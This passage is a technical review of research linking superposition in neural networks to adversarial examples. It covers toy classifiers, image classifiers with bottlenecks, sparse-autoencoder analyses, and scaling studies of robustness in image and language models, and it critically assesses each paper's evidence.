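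The accuracy figures are consistent with this. With two dimensions, the trained networks classified nearly all inputs correctly at every density when there were three classes, but with four classes their accuracy was only 67 percent when all the numbers were nonzero.

The same arrangement works for any k classes in k − 1 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the network cannot classify every possible input correctly, because some change in the balance of evidence between the classes leaves the activations and the prediction unchanged even when the correct class changes. Training on sparse data keeps such errors rare among ordinary inputs, but an attacker can search for inputs that cause them. So superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples here only if the interference affects the classes unequally.

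### Arrangement or low rank?

A bottleneck also limits the rank of the map from inputs to scores, which is the number of independent directions in which the scores can vary. Other researchers have explained the vulnerability of low-rank networks using their singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions.

In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) blame the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. They trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on MNIST with low-rank layers that had 80 percent fewer parameters, and the layers' condition numbers rose sharply. They argue that some singular values grow very large to make up for the missing parameters. When they kept the singular values within a narrow band during training, their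 low-rank networks matched or exceeded the robust accuracy of the full networks.

In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the toy classifier, focus on the largest singular value of a weight matrix. If a matrix W has a fixed Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F spread evenly over r singular values, each singular value is ‖W‖_F/√r. A matrix that relies on fewer directions therefore amplifies a perturbation along one of them more strongly. Barsbey and colleagues found this weakness in networks that were compressible for several different reasons, and it persisted under adversarial training.

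Poor conditioning cannot explain why the pentagon is vulnerable, because both singular values of its encoder are √2.5, which gives a condition number of 1, the lowest possible. Amplification is a better explanation. The complete map from inputs to scores has two nonzero singular values, both equal to 2.5, whereas with five perpendicular directions it would have five singular values of 1. The pentagon also has 2.5 classes per dimension, so for evenly spread directions, the amplification and superposition accounts both predict that a network becomes more sensitive as the number of classes per dimension rises.

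The superposition account also predicts which inputs an attack will change. Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two three-class models of the same rank. In an attack from class 1 to class 2, the third class has weight 0 in one model and −√2 in the other.

Unit vectors in a plane can produce both weights. If classes 1 and 2 are at 0 and 90 degrees, a third vector at 225 degrees gives a weight of 0, and one at 315 degrees gives −√2. In both cases, the encoder's singular values are √2 and 1, and the overlaps between vectors have the same sizes. Only the sign of one overlap differs.

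That sign determines whether an attacker can exploit the third class. With the third direction at 225 degrees, the margin between classes 1 and 2 depends only on the evidence for those two classes, so no attack can reverse their scores without also reversing their evidence. With the third direction at 315 degrees, an attack from class 2 to class 1 reverses the signs of all the weights, so raising the evidence for class 3 now helps the attacker. For example, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes the input (0, 1, 0) to (0.25, 0.75, 0.35), where classes 1 and 2 have equal scores although class 2 has three times as much evidence.

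Rank, singular values and the number of features per dimension (1.5 in both models) are therefore too coarse to predict this difference. Predicting an attack requires the full pattern of overlaps, including their signs.

### Why attacks transfer

The pattern of overlaps also matters for transfer. Take a model and rotate all its encoder and decoder directions by the same orthogonal matrix Q. The encoder becomes QW_e, each decoder row w becomes Qw, and the best attack becomes

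(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_b − Qw_a) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_b − w_a) = W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The original and the rotated copy share the same best attacks. This is Proposition 2, and it is less surprising than it may sound. The rotation cancels out of the scores as well, so the two models give the same output for every input and are the same classifier written in different coordinates. The open question is whether separately trained networks end up as approximately rotated copies of one another.

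Stevinson and colleagues tested whether correlations in the data make this happen. They trained networks on three kinds of data:

- **Uncorrelated:** each number is active independently of the others.
- **Paired:** each number has a partner in another class, and the two are active together.
- **Global:** the classes form a cycle, and neighbours in the cycle are often active together.

The similarity between two networks is the correlation between their sets of cosines, each computed over all pairs of directions within a network. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the similarity was 0.18 for uncorrelated data, 0.47 for paired data and 0.92 for global correlations. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it was 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Attack transfer increased in the same order. In the 2026 version of the paper, 5 percent of attacks transferred between networks trained on uncorrelated data, 33 percent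 with paired data and 98 percent with global correlations. The 2025 version gives 18, 32 and 94 percent for 7 classes in 2 dimensions.

One comparison in the 2025 version is evidence that correlated data doesn't raise transfer simply by making every network easier to attack. With four classes, two dimensions and a perturbation limit of 0.05, robust accuracy was almost the same for uncorrelated data (94.9 percent) and fully correlated data (95.8 percent), but the transfer rate was 21.2 percent for uncorrelated data and 98.4 percent for fully correlated data.

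The replication found that similarity and transfer both rise with correlation, though by different amounts. Its results conflict with part of the explanation by Stevinson and colleagues, who say that networks arrange features that are often active together so as to reduce interference between them. The replicators varied how often paired classes occurred together. When the bottleneck had room to spare, the paired classes' directions stayed nearly perpendicular, as the explanation predicts. When it was too narrow, the directions moved towards each other until they shared a single axis. Correlations can therefore determine the geometry without reducing interference between features that occur together.

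### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Their counterexample to necessity is a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder after division by 113. It represents each number by the sines and cosines of about seven frequencies and combines these using trigonometric identities. Its features have perpendicular directions, so they are not in superposition.

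The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 at that number's position and zeros elsewhere. The attacker may add a small amount to every entry. This distorts the sines and cosines, and the network gives the wrong answer if enough frequencies are distorted at once. For the sum 0 + 0, PGD needed a perturbation of length 0.17. Stevinson and colleagues also built a perturbation from the network's frequencies, without using gradients, and it succeeded at a length of 0.22. An attack that changed only one entry needed a length of 0.97. None of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies.

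Certified training is a defence that guarantees correct answers within a chosen perturbation limit. It raised robust accuracy from 0 to 85 percent when each entry could change by at most 0.005. Larger perturbations still caused misclassifications by distorting the same frequencies.

As with the toy classifier, researchers could construct attacks on this network from what it represents, and those attacks failed on networks that represent things differently. Both properties can therefore occur without superposition. Finding them in an image classifier, such as those Stevinson and colleagues later tested, is consistent with superposition but does not show that superposition causes them.

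## Image classifiers with narrow and wide final layers

In the toy classifier, the experimenter chooses which inputs are evidence for which class. In an image classifier, the evidence is patterns across thousands of pixels, and many nonlinear layers separate the pixels from the class scores. To test whether overlaps between classes still shape attacks on image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues added a bottleneck of adjustable width to the end of ordinary ones and trained the networks from scratch.

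Their main network is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence. It has 12 layers of 384 dimensions. They repeated the work with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and with MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor the attention mechanism of transformers. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32 by 32 pixels, with 10 and 100 classes), STL-10 (96 by 96 pixels, 10 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels, 200 classes). STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled images, too few to train the transformer, so they used ResNet-50 on that dataset.

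The last part of each network maps its activations linearly to a vector h with m dimensions, then computes a score z_c = w_c · h for each of the k classes, where w_c is the class direction. The width m ranged from k/5 to k, which is 2 to 10 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 20 to 100 for CIFAR-100. For each width, Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds and attacked them with PGD. In most experiments the attacker could change each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range. Since a photograph has no groups to add up again after the attack, they counted an attack as successful whenever the predicted class changed.

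### Two profiles of an attack

Suppose a perturbation δ changes the prediction from a source class s to a target class t. Stevinson and colleagues describe the attack with two lists that have one number per class. The input-space profile measures how strongly the perturbation pushes towards each class:

a_c = g_c · δ, where g_c = ∂z_c/∂x

Here g_c is the gradient of the score of class c, the direction in pixel space that raises the score fastest. The latent profile needs no image at all, only the final weights:

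r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s)

This is how much each score would change if h moved along the difference between the target and source directions. If interference in the final layer shapes the attack, classes with a high r_c should also have a high a_c, even when they are neither the source nor the target.

For each successful attack, the researchers computed the correlation between the two lists, leaving out the source class s and the target class t. Any successful attack pushes towards t and away from s, and the latent profile is positive for t and negative for s by construction, so including those two classes would inflate the correlation regardless of the values for the other classes.

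A little algebra shows what the correlation measures. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the pixels. Since z_c = w_c · h, the gradient g_c equals Jᵀw_c, and so

a_c = w_c · (Jδ)

To a first approximation, the attack changes the bottleneck activations by Jδ, where J is determined by the earlier layers. Both profiles measure a vector in the bottleneck along the same class directions, which come from the final layer, and they agree perfectly if Jδ is parallel to w_t − w_s.

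Some agreement is inevitable, because a successful attack must raise the target's score relative to the source's. In a two-dimensional bottleneck, this leaves little room to move h in any other direction. If ten class directions are evenly spaced in a plane and Jδ is equally likely to point at any angle within 90 degrees of w_t − w_s, the correlation over the other eight classes averages roughly 0.6 to 0.7, depending on the pair of classes. The fair baseline for a very narrow bottleneck is therefore well above zero.

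### Narrower bottlenecks, stronger correlations

The table gives the mean correlation for each network and dataset, with the width of the bottleneck as a fraction of the number of classes.

| Network and dataset | m/k = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| ViT, Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
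| ResNet-50, STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The correlation falls in every row as the bottleneck widens. In one attack on a narrow transformer, the perturbation that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship", as expected from the final weights. The trend holds when the attacker may change each pixel by 8/255, although the correlation falls less steeply (from 0.78 to 0.30 for the transformer on CIFAR-10). The trend also does not depend on the narrow networks being bad classifiers. The transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 89 to 59 percent as its bottleneck narrowed, but ResNet-50 still reached 94.5 percent with two dimensions and showed the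 same trend.

The arrangement of the class directions explains much of the fall on CIFAR-10. Stevinson and colleagues measured mean interference, the average absolute cosine between pairs of class directions. In the transformer it was 0.61 with two dimensions and 0.12 with ten. Ten evenly spaced directions in a plane also have a mean of 0.61. With nine or more dimensions, ten directions can all be equally far apart, with pairwise cosines of −1/9 and a mean interference of 0.11. The trained networks therefore seem to spread their classes about as evenly as the space allows. When all the directions are equally far apart, each class other than the source and target overlaps equally with both, so its r_c is zero and the attack has nothing left to correlate with. The same arrangement did no harm in the toy classifier.

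With 100 classes in 100 dimensions, equal spacing would give a mean interference of 0.01, but the transformer's was 0.06. Some classes overlap more than others, which may be why the transformer's correlation on CIFAR-100 was still 0.34 at that width.

### The same overlaps in separately trained networks

Networks trained from different random seeds developed similar overlaps. The correlation between their pairwise cosines was 0.99 for CIFAR-10 with two dimensions and 0.80 with ten, and about 0.9 for CIFAR-100 at every width. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to have neighbouring directions.

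The explanation of transfer requires shared geometry, but Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in the toy classifier. Their proof that rotated copies share the same best attacks also assumes that the encoders match. In an image classifier, the encoder is the entire network before the final layer, and two networks could arrange their classes identically but use different pixels to tell those classes apart.

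### Weight decay in place of a bottleneck

Most image classifiers have more dimensions than classes in their final layer, so results from an artificial bottleneck may not apply to them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore trained transformers on CIFAR-10 without a bottleneck, leaving 384 dimensions for ten classes. They varied the weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Strong weight decay concentrates the activations in fewer directions. They measured the effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to account for 95 percent of the variance.

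| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation of the profiles | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Training alone can therefore give a network the signature of a bottleneck. With weight decay at 0.1, the setting used in the other experiments, the correlation was only 0.14, and high correlations appeared only when weight decay was at least seven times as strong. The correlation also began to rise while the effective dimension was still 12 or 10, which is enough to keep ten classes equally far apart, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the whole cause.

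The researchers conclude that standard regularization may create adversarial vulnerabilities. That conclusion goes beyond this experiment, which measured the structure of the attacks but not how many succeeded.

### Robustness barely changes

For the transformer on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues also reported how often attacks succeed. They compared PGD with 15 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and weather effects, which degrade an image without anyone searching for a weakness. The fifth column below divides accuracy after the attack by clean accuracy, giving the share of correctly classified images that survive. (The interference figures come from a separate table, where clean accuracies differ from these by about one point at most.)

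| Dimensions | Mean interference | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Share surviving attack | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% | 77.2% |

In this table, accuracy under corruption closely follows clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack stays low at every width. Stevinson and colleagues use this difference to answer the objection that a narrow bottleneck simply makes a worse network, and that worse networks are more fragile in every way, in which case accuracy under corruption and under attack should fall together. They infer that adversarial vulnerability is not a side effect of lost capacity, and call the pattern consistent with a targeted geometric mechanism.

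The first inference is reasonable, but the same flat column counts against the proposed mechanism, at least in the final layer. From the narrowest transformer to the widest, mean interference falls by a factor of five, but accuracy after the attack rises by only 2.3 points. In the toy classifier with two dimensions, going from one class per dimension to four cut robust accuracy from 98.7 to 11.1 percent. If interference in the final layer determined how vulnerable an image classifier is, the widest transformer should have been much more robust than the narrowest. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the wide network still classified a slightly smaller share correctly afterwards.

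That last difference probably doesn't mean that interference protects a network. The images that a network with 58 percent accuracy gets right are likely to be the easy ones, which lie further from any decision boundary. Comparing the same images across all four widths would remove this bias.

A weaker attack might also reveal a difference between the narrow and wide networks. At every width, PGD fools the network on at least 80 percent of the images it classifies correctly, which leaves little room for the narrow networks to do worse. Robust accuracy at several smaller perturbation limits, or the smallest perturbation that fools each network, would be more informative than accuracy at one limit. The simplest reading of the present figures, though, is that the final layer influences which classes an attack pushes up and down, while something else determines how easily the attack succeeds.

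Shi and colleagues describe the evidence from deep networks as more indirect than the evidence from the toy classifier. They accept the comparison with corruptions as a way to separate adversarial behaviour from a general loss of predictive capacity, but consider it an open question how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally.

### Earlier layers

Superposition could still be the cause if it acts before the final layer. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions doesn't change the transformer's 12 layers, which have 384 dimensions each and may represent far more than 384 features, such as edges, textures and parts of objects. The number of features in those layers can't be inferred from the number of classes.

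To a first approximation, the shortest perturbation (in the ℓ2 norm) that makes the scores of the source and target equal has length

(z_s − z_t) / ‖Jᵀ(w_t − w_s)‖

The class directions w_s and w_t belong to the final layer, but J depends on all the layers before it. Interference in those layers could let small changes in many pixels add up to a large change in h. J would then be large, and the network would be vulnerable even if its class directions were well arranged. J could also be large for reasons unrelated to superposition, such as the accumulation of many small effects that Goodfellow and colleagues described in linear models. The flat robustness figures are compatible with both explanations.

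Stevinson and colleagues point out that attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples in networks short of capacity and a secondary cause in others.

They took a first look at the earlier layers using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Their version has 12 layers and classifies about 70 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on that task. They used existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that expand its 768 dimensions into 49,152 candidate features, and compared 10,000 images with their attacked versions.

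Before comparing features, they had to check that an SAE does not erase the attack. They replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network on it. For three of the four layers tested, accuracy was still 99 percent on the original images, all of which the model had classified correctly, and rose only from 0 to 1 or 2 percent on the attacked images. The SAEs at these layers therefore preserved the content of the images and most of the attack. The reconstruction was poorer at the last layer, where it lowered accuracy on the original images by 14 points and undid the attack on 11 percent of the attacked images.

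The comparisons covered how many features were active, how strongly they were active, and how many of them an image shared with its attacked or noisy version. None measured the angles between feature directions, so they do not test whether the attacks exploit interference. Stevinson and colleagues present the comparisons as a feasibility study.

### A pretrained network loses the pattern

The similarity between separately trained networks disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues used a more capable network. They took a larger transformer pretrained on about 15 million ImageNet photographs, adapted it to CIFAR-10 and added the same kind of bottleneck. The class directions were again roughly evenly spaced, but their order varied randomly from one initialization to the next.

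They call this neural collapse, in which a classifier separates its classes so completely that the representations of each class gather around one point and the classes lie at equal distances from each other. They attribute the pattern in the other networks to the networks' mistakes. A network that often confuses cats with dogs gives them neighbouring directions, and because every network trained only on CIFAR-10 confuses the same pairs, they all arrive at similar arrangements. The pretrained transformer classified almost every image correctly, so no pair of classes was harder than the others.

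In the toy experiments, correlations in the data fixed the geometry, but here the geometry varied even though the dataset was the same. This weakens part of the explanation for why attacks transfer. If attacks transfer because networks arrange the classes in the same way, they should transfer poorly between several such pretrained networks. The researchers did not report that test or the pretrained network's robust accuracy. A high transfer rate would suggest that transfer depends on earlier layers, which these networks share because they start from the same pretrained weights.

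### Does scale help?

Stevinson and colleagues doubt that the extra dimensions of a larger network lead to less interference and fewer adversarial examples. They argue that internet text contains a long tail of useful concepts. In their view, larger language models therefore use their extra capacity to represent more features and remain in superposition, and they cite evidence that SAEs need larger dictionaries for larger models. They conjecture that their findings remain relevant at any scale, but leave it to future work to test whether interference governs attacks on frontier models.

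*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) has the most systematic measurements of how robustness changes with size in language models. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), into classifiers for tasks such as recognizing spam. One of their attacks, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends ten tokens to the text and uses gradients to choose better replacements, much as PGD uses gradients to adjust pixels.

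Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given robustness. They kept any initial advantage but did not extend it.

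These classifiers also provide evidence about superposition, although Howe and colleagues did not set out to test it. They replaced each model's output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that separates two classes. Even the smallest model has ample room to represent two classes. The classifiers were still easy to fool, so language models can be vulnerable without crowding in the output layer. Interference between features in the intermediate layers could still be a cause.

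Newer results are also mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models, which score the quality of a text, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often as size increased. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes the resources an attack needs from its eventual success. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family multiplied the resources needed by 20 for the GCG attack, but by only 2.8 for JailBroken, a less resource-intensive attack. The final success rates were similar across sizes. Part of the increase in resources may come from running a larger model, since both attacks have to query it.

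*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit for images. Across 36 classifiers, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the success rate of attacks, and a tenfold increase in training data with a drop of 3.2 points. But the attacks were geometric masks, corruptions and style changes that used no knowledge of the network. This trend may not extend to attacks that search for the worst perturbation, because accuracy under corruption and accuracy under PGD behaved quite differently in the transformers with bottlenecks. Zimmerli and colleagues do cite earlier work in which larger ImageNet models resisted such attacks better.

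### Crowded output layers in language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides measurements of whether scale reduces superposition in one layer, the output layer. It examined four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and treated each token as a feature and the token's row of output weights as that feature's direction.

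They distinguish weak superposition, in which a network represents only the most frequent features, from strong superposition, in which it represents all of them, with overlaps. Every language model they examined was in strong superposition, because no token's row had shrunk to zero even though there were far more tokens than dimensions. The mean squared overlap between tokens was roughly inversely proportional to the model's width.

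That rate is what the geometry of strong superposition predicts. For ν directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

which approaches 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. Squaring gives 1/m. However, directions chosen at random also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so this measurement shows that the output layers are crowded without showing that training has packed them carefully.

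Liu and colleagues use the result to explain why larger language models perform better. In a variant of the ReLU output model, the loss under strong superposition fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, because the error came mainly from squared overlaps. In the real models, the part of the loss that depends on width fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). The agreement is some evidence for this explanation, but deeper layers also improve as models grow, and Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis measured only the output layer.

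A model ten times as wide with the same vocabulary has a tenth as many tokens per dimension. If squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, the largest shift an attacker could cause in one readout would fall by a factor of about three, by the formula from the reconstruction model. This calculation assumes the attacker can change the features directly, but someone attacking a language model chooses its input text. It also leaves out the intermediate layers, where the number of features may grow with width.

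Weight decay had opposite effects in the two lines of work. Stronger weight decay reduced superposition in the toy model of Liu and colleagues, but in the transformers trained on CIFAR-10 it made attacks follow the overlaps between classes more closely. This is probably because the toy model can keep its weights small by dropping rare features, while an image classifier needs all ten of its classes and can only do so by representing them in fewer dimensions. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, those models should also be easier to attack, but Liu and colleagues did not measure their robustness.

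## Adversarial training as a test in toy models and ResNet18

Widening the last layer of an image classifier barely changed its robustness. If superposition makes such networks vulnerable, it probably does so in earlier layers, where nobody yet knows how to add or remove it. Gorton and Lewis instead took networks that adversarial training had made robust and checked whether they had less superposition than ordinary ones.

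### The argument for a primary cause

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, partly because it could explain six known facts. Elhage and colleagues had already connected four of them with superposition: adversarial examples exist, they transfer between networks, and robust networks are less accurate on ordinary inputs and easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis add that an attacker can exploit overlapping features at every layer, so the errors accumulate. They also argue that perturbations look like noise because they combine many otherwise unrelated features that overlap with the target. Finally, a network trained on attacked images with the wrong labels can learn to classify ordinary images correctly, which they attribute to the mixtures of useful features in the perturbations.

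Researchers already knew all six facts, so the list shows that superposition is compatible with them, not that it predicted them. Some also have simpler explanations. For example, the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues also implies that a perturbation would look like noise, because it consists of many tiny pixel changes. The main evidence for superposition therefore comes from the experiments.

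### Less superposition after adversarial training

For the toy experiments, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 ReLU output models with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions, at feature densities from 1 down to 0.1. With the attack from the original 2022 experiment, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. This is less decisive than it may seem, because both quantities rise with sparsity, and any two quantities that rise steadily with sparsity will be highly correlated.

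Gorton and Lewis's own noise-plus-gradient attack gave a less regular curve. Vulnerability rose overall but dipped where the features formed antipodal pairs, at two features per dimension. They don't explain the dip, but conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others with the same amount of superposition.

A calculation with directions of length one and no bias supports the conjecture. In an antipodal pair, the two readouts are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. They always have opposite signs, so the ReLU sets one of them to zero on every input, and the total squared change in the outputs under an attack of length ε is at most 2ε². In a triangle, two equally active features leave two readouts above zero, and that change can reach 2.25ε². The triangle is therefore more vulnerable than the pair on such inputs, even though it has 1.5 features per dimension and the pair has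 2. Pairs also have no positive overlaps, so the model doesn't need a negative bias or the longer directions that compensate for it and amplify attacks. Either effect could contribute to the dip, but the calculation does not show which one did.

Gorton and Lewis adversarially trained a second set of models for 150,000 steps on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models were harder to attack and had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary models. In one pair they compared closely, features overlapped about half as much on average in the robust model. Attacked inputs activated many interfering features in the ordinary model but few in the robust one. They describe this as the first evidence that robustness affects superposition, although Elhage and colleagues had already reduced superposition through adversarial training in their brief test.

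This comparison avoids a weakness of the sparsity experiment, because both models in a pair learn from equally sparse data. But adversarial training rewards robustness directly, and a model may become robust in several ways at once. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so a fall in that number cannot fully explain their gain in robustness.

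Part of the fall could also come from the measure's dependence on the scale of the weights. Adversarial training might shorten the directions, because smaller weights amplify a perturbation less. Multiplying every weight by 0.71 would halve the measure and all the overlaps without removing any features or changing any angles. The robust models did keep very similar geometric arrangements, as they would if their weights had only shrunk. But shrinkage is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since a model with weights that small would return only about half of each feature's value. Comparing feature dimensionality, which doesn't depend on scale, would show how much of the fall is not due to shrinkage.

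### Robust versions of ResNet18

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used publicly available ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet. One was trained normally (ε = 0), and the others were trained adversarially with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 1, 3 or 5. They trained SAEs on the output of each of the network's four stages, with eight times as many candidate features as dimensions. Some of the SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients for each input (k = 8, 16 or 32). For a given k, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

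The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, which are the widths of ResNet-50. A standard ResNet18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512, and Stevinson and colleagues also give 512 for its final representation. Either the widths or the name of the network must be wrong. The comparison between robustness levels could still hold, since all the networks presumably had the same architecture. But the size of the SAEs is uncertain by a factor of four, since the largest would have 4,096 candidate features if the network was a ResNet18 and 16,384 if it was a ResNet-50.

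A more serious problem is that reconstruction error can fall for reasons unrelated to superposition. Suppose two networks store all their features at right angles, but a typical input activates 40 features in one and 30 in the other. An SAE limited to 32 coefficients has to leave out eight features in the first network and none in the second. Its error is therefore lower for the second network, even though neither has superposition.

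Other differences could have the same effect. If a robust network's activations vary mostly along a few directions, a few coefficients can reconstruct them well, regardless of the angles between its features. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, so a robust network may retain less information about each image. Gorton and Lewis did standardize each network's activations, so the robust networks did not score better merely because their activations were smaller.

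They say that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error, and that their theory deserves credit for predicting a surprising result. It deserves some, but the alternatives above are easy to test. One test is whether principal component analysis, which never finds more directions than there are dimensions, also reconstructs the robust networks better. Another is to compare the robust networks with ordinary networks whose accuracy is equally low, for example because their training stopped early. Shi and colleagues also judge that untested confounds limit this evidence. The result may also depend on the choice of measure. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used a different calculation based on SAEs and found that adversarial training can increase the number of features.

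### More active features under attack

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE features were active on ordinary and attacked images. If attacks exploit interference, they should activate extra features, because each extra active feature can interfere with others in the next layer. The table gives the averages over 100,000 images. The single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method.

| Layer | Ordinary images | Single-step attack | PGD |
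|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, while the single-step attack left it almost unchanged. Gorton and Lewis infer that a repeated attack can better exploit the interference that builds up across layers. But they don't report how often each attack succeeded. If the single-step attack also fooled the network on most images, an attack can succeed without activating many extra features in the last stage.

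The increase under PGD could also arise because PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, which can push the final activations far outside their usual range. An SAE trained on ordinary images may need many more coefficients to describe such activations, whether or not the network's features overlap. Random noise of the same size would be too weak a control for this. A better control would be to stop PGD as soon as the prediction changes, or to compare attacked images with ordinary images whose activations are equally large.

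Even if SAEs measured superposition perfectly, the experiment would show only that adversarial training reduces it. To show that superposition causes vulnerability, one would have to change superposition and measure the effect on robustness, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they cannot do in a real network. Adversarial training might remove features that are easy to manipulate, and an older theory gives a reason to expect this. The network would then be more robust because those features are gone, and it would have less superposition because fewer features remain.

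### Non-robust features

The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper is a reply to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which attributes vulnerability to the data. Images contain patterns that help to predict the correct class, but a tiny perturbation can reverse these patterns. Training only for accuracy does not prevent a network from relying on them.

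Their definitions use a problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. This is a broader meaning than in the superposition literature, because f describes the data and doesn't have to correspond to a direction in any network. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

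It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled it with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. With random target classes, the new network reached 63.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for training on the original images. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the target classes that also holds for ordinary images.

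Some of this accuracy may come from robust features, because a perturbation can also strengthen these slightly. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a network can learn a little from this leakage. A second version of the experiment avoids the problem by always using the same target for each class, such as cat for every dog. The robust features then consistently point to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing. The new network still reached 43.7 percent accuracy.

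### Can interference explain the mislabelled images?

The toy classifier shows that interference can reproduce the result with random targets. In the pentagon, averaged over all source classes, the best attacks on a target class t change the evidence for class i in proportion to v_i · v_t. The original network uses these same values as weights when it scores class t. A new classifier that learns this pattern therefore copies the original scores and classifies ordinary sparse inputs about as well as the original network, even though its training labels were random. This fits Gorton and Lewis's explanation that perturbations contain mixtures of useful features, so the version with random targets cannot distinguish the two theories.

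Fixed targets are harder to explain this way. Suppose every input of class 1 is labeled 2, every input of class 2 is labeled 3, and so on around the pentagon. The smallest sufficient attack changes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to about (0.86, 0.14, 0.22, 0, −0.22). The evidence for class 1 is still by far the strongest signal, and it predicts label 2 perfectly. A simple classifier would learn the shifted labels and fail on ordinary inputs.

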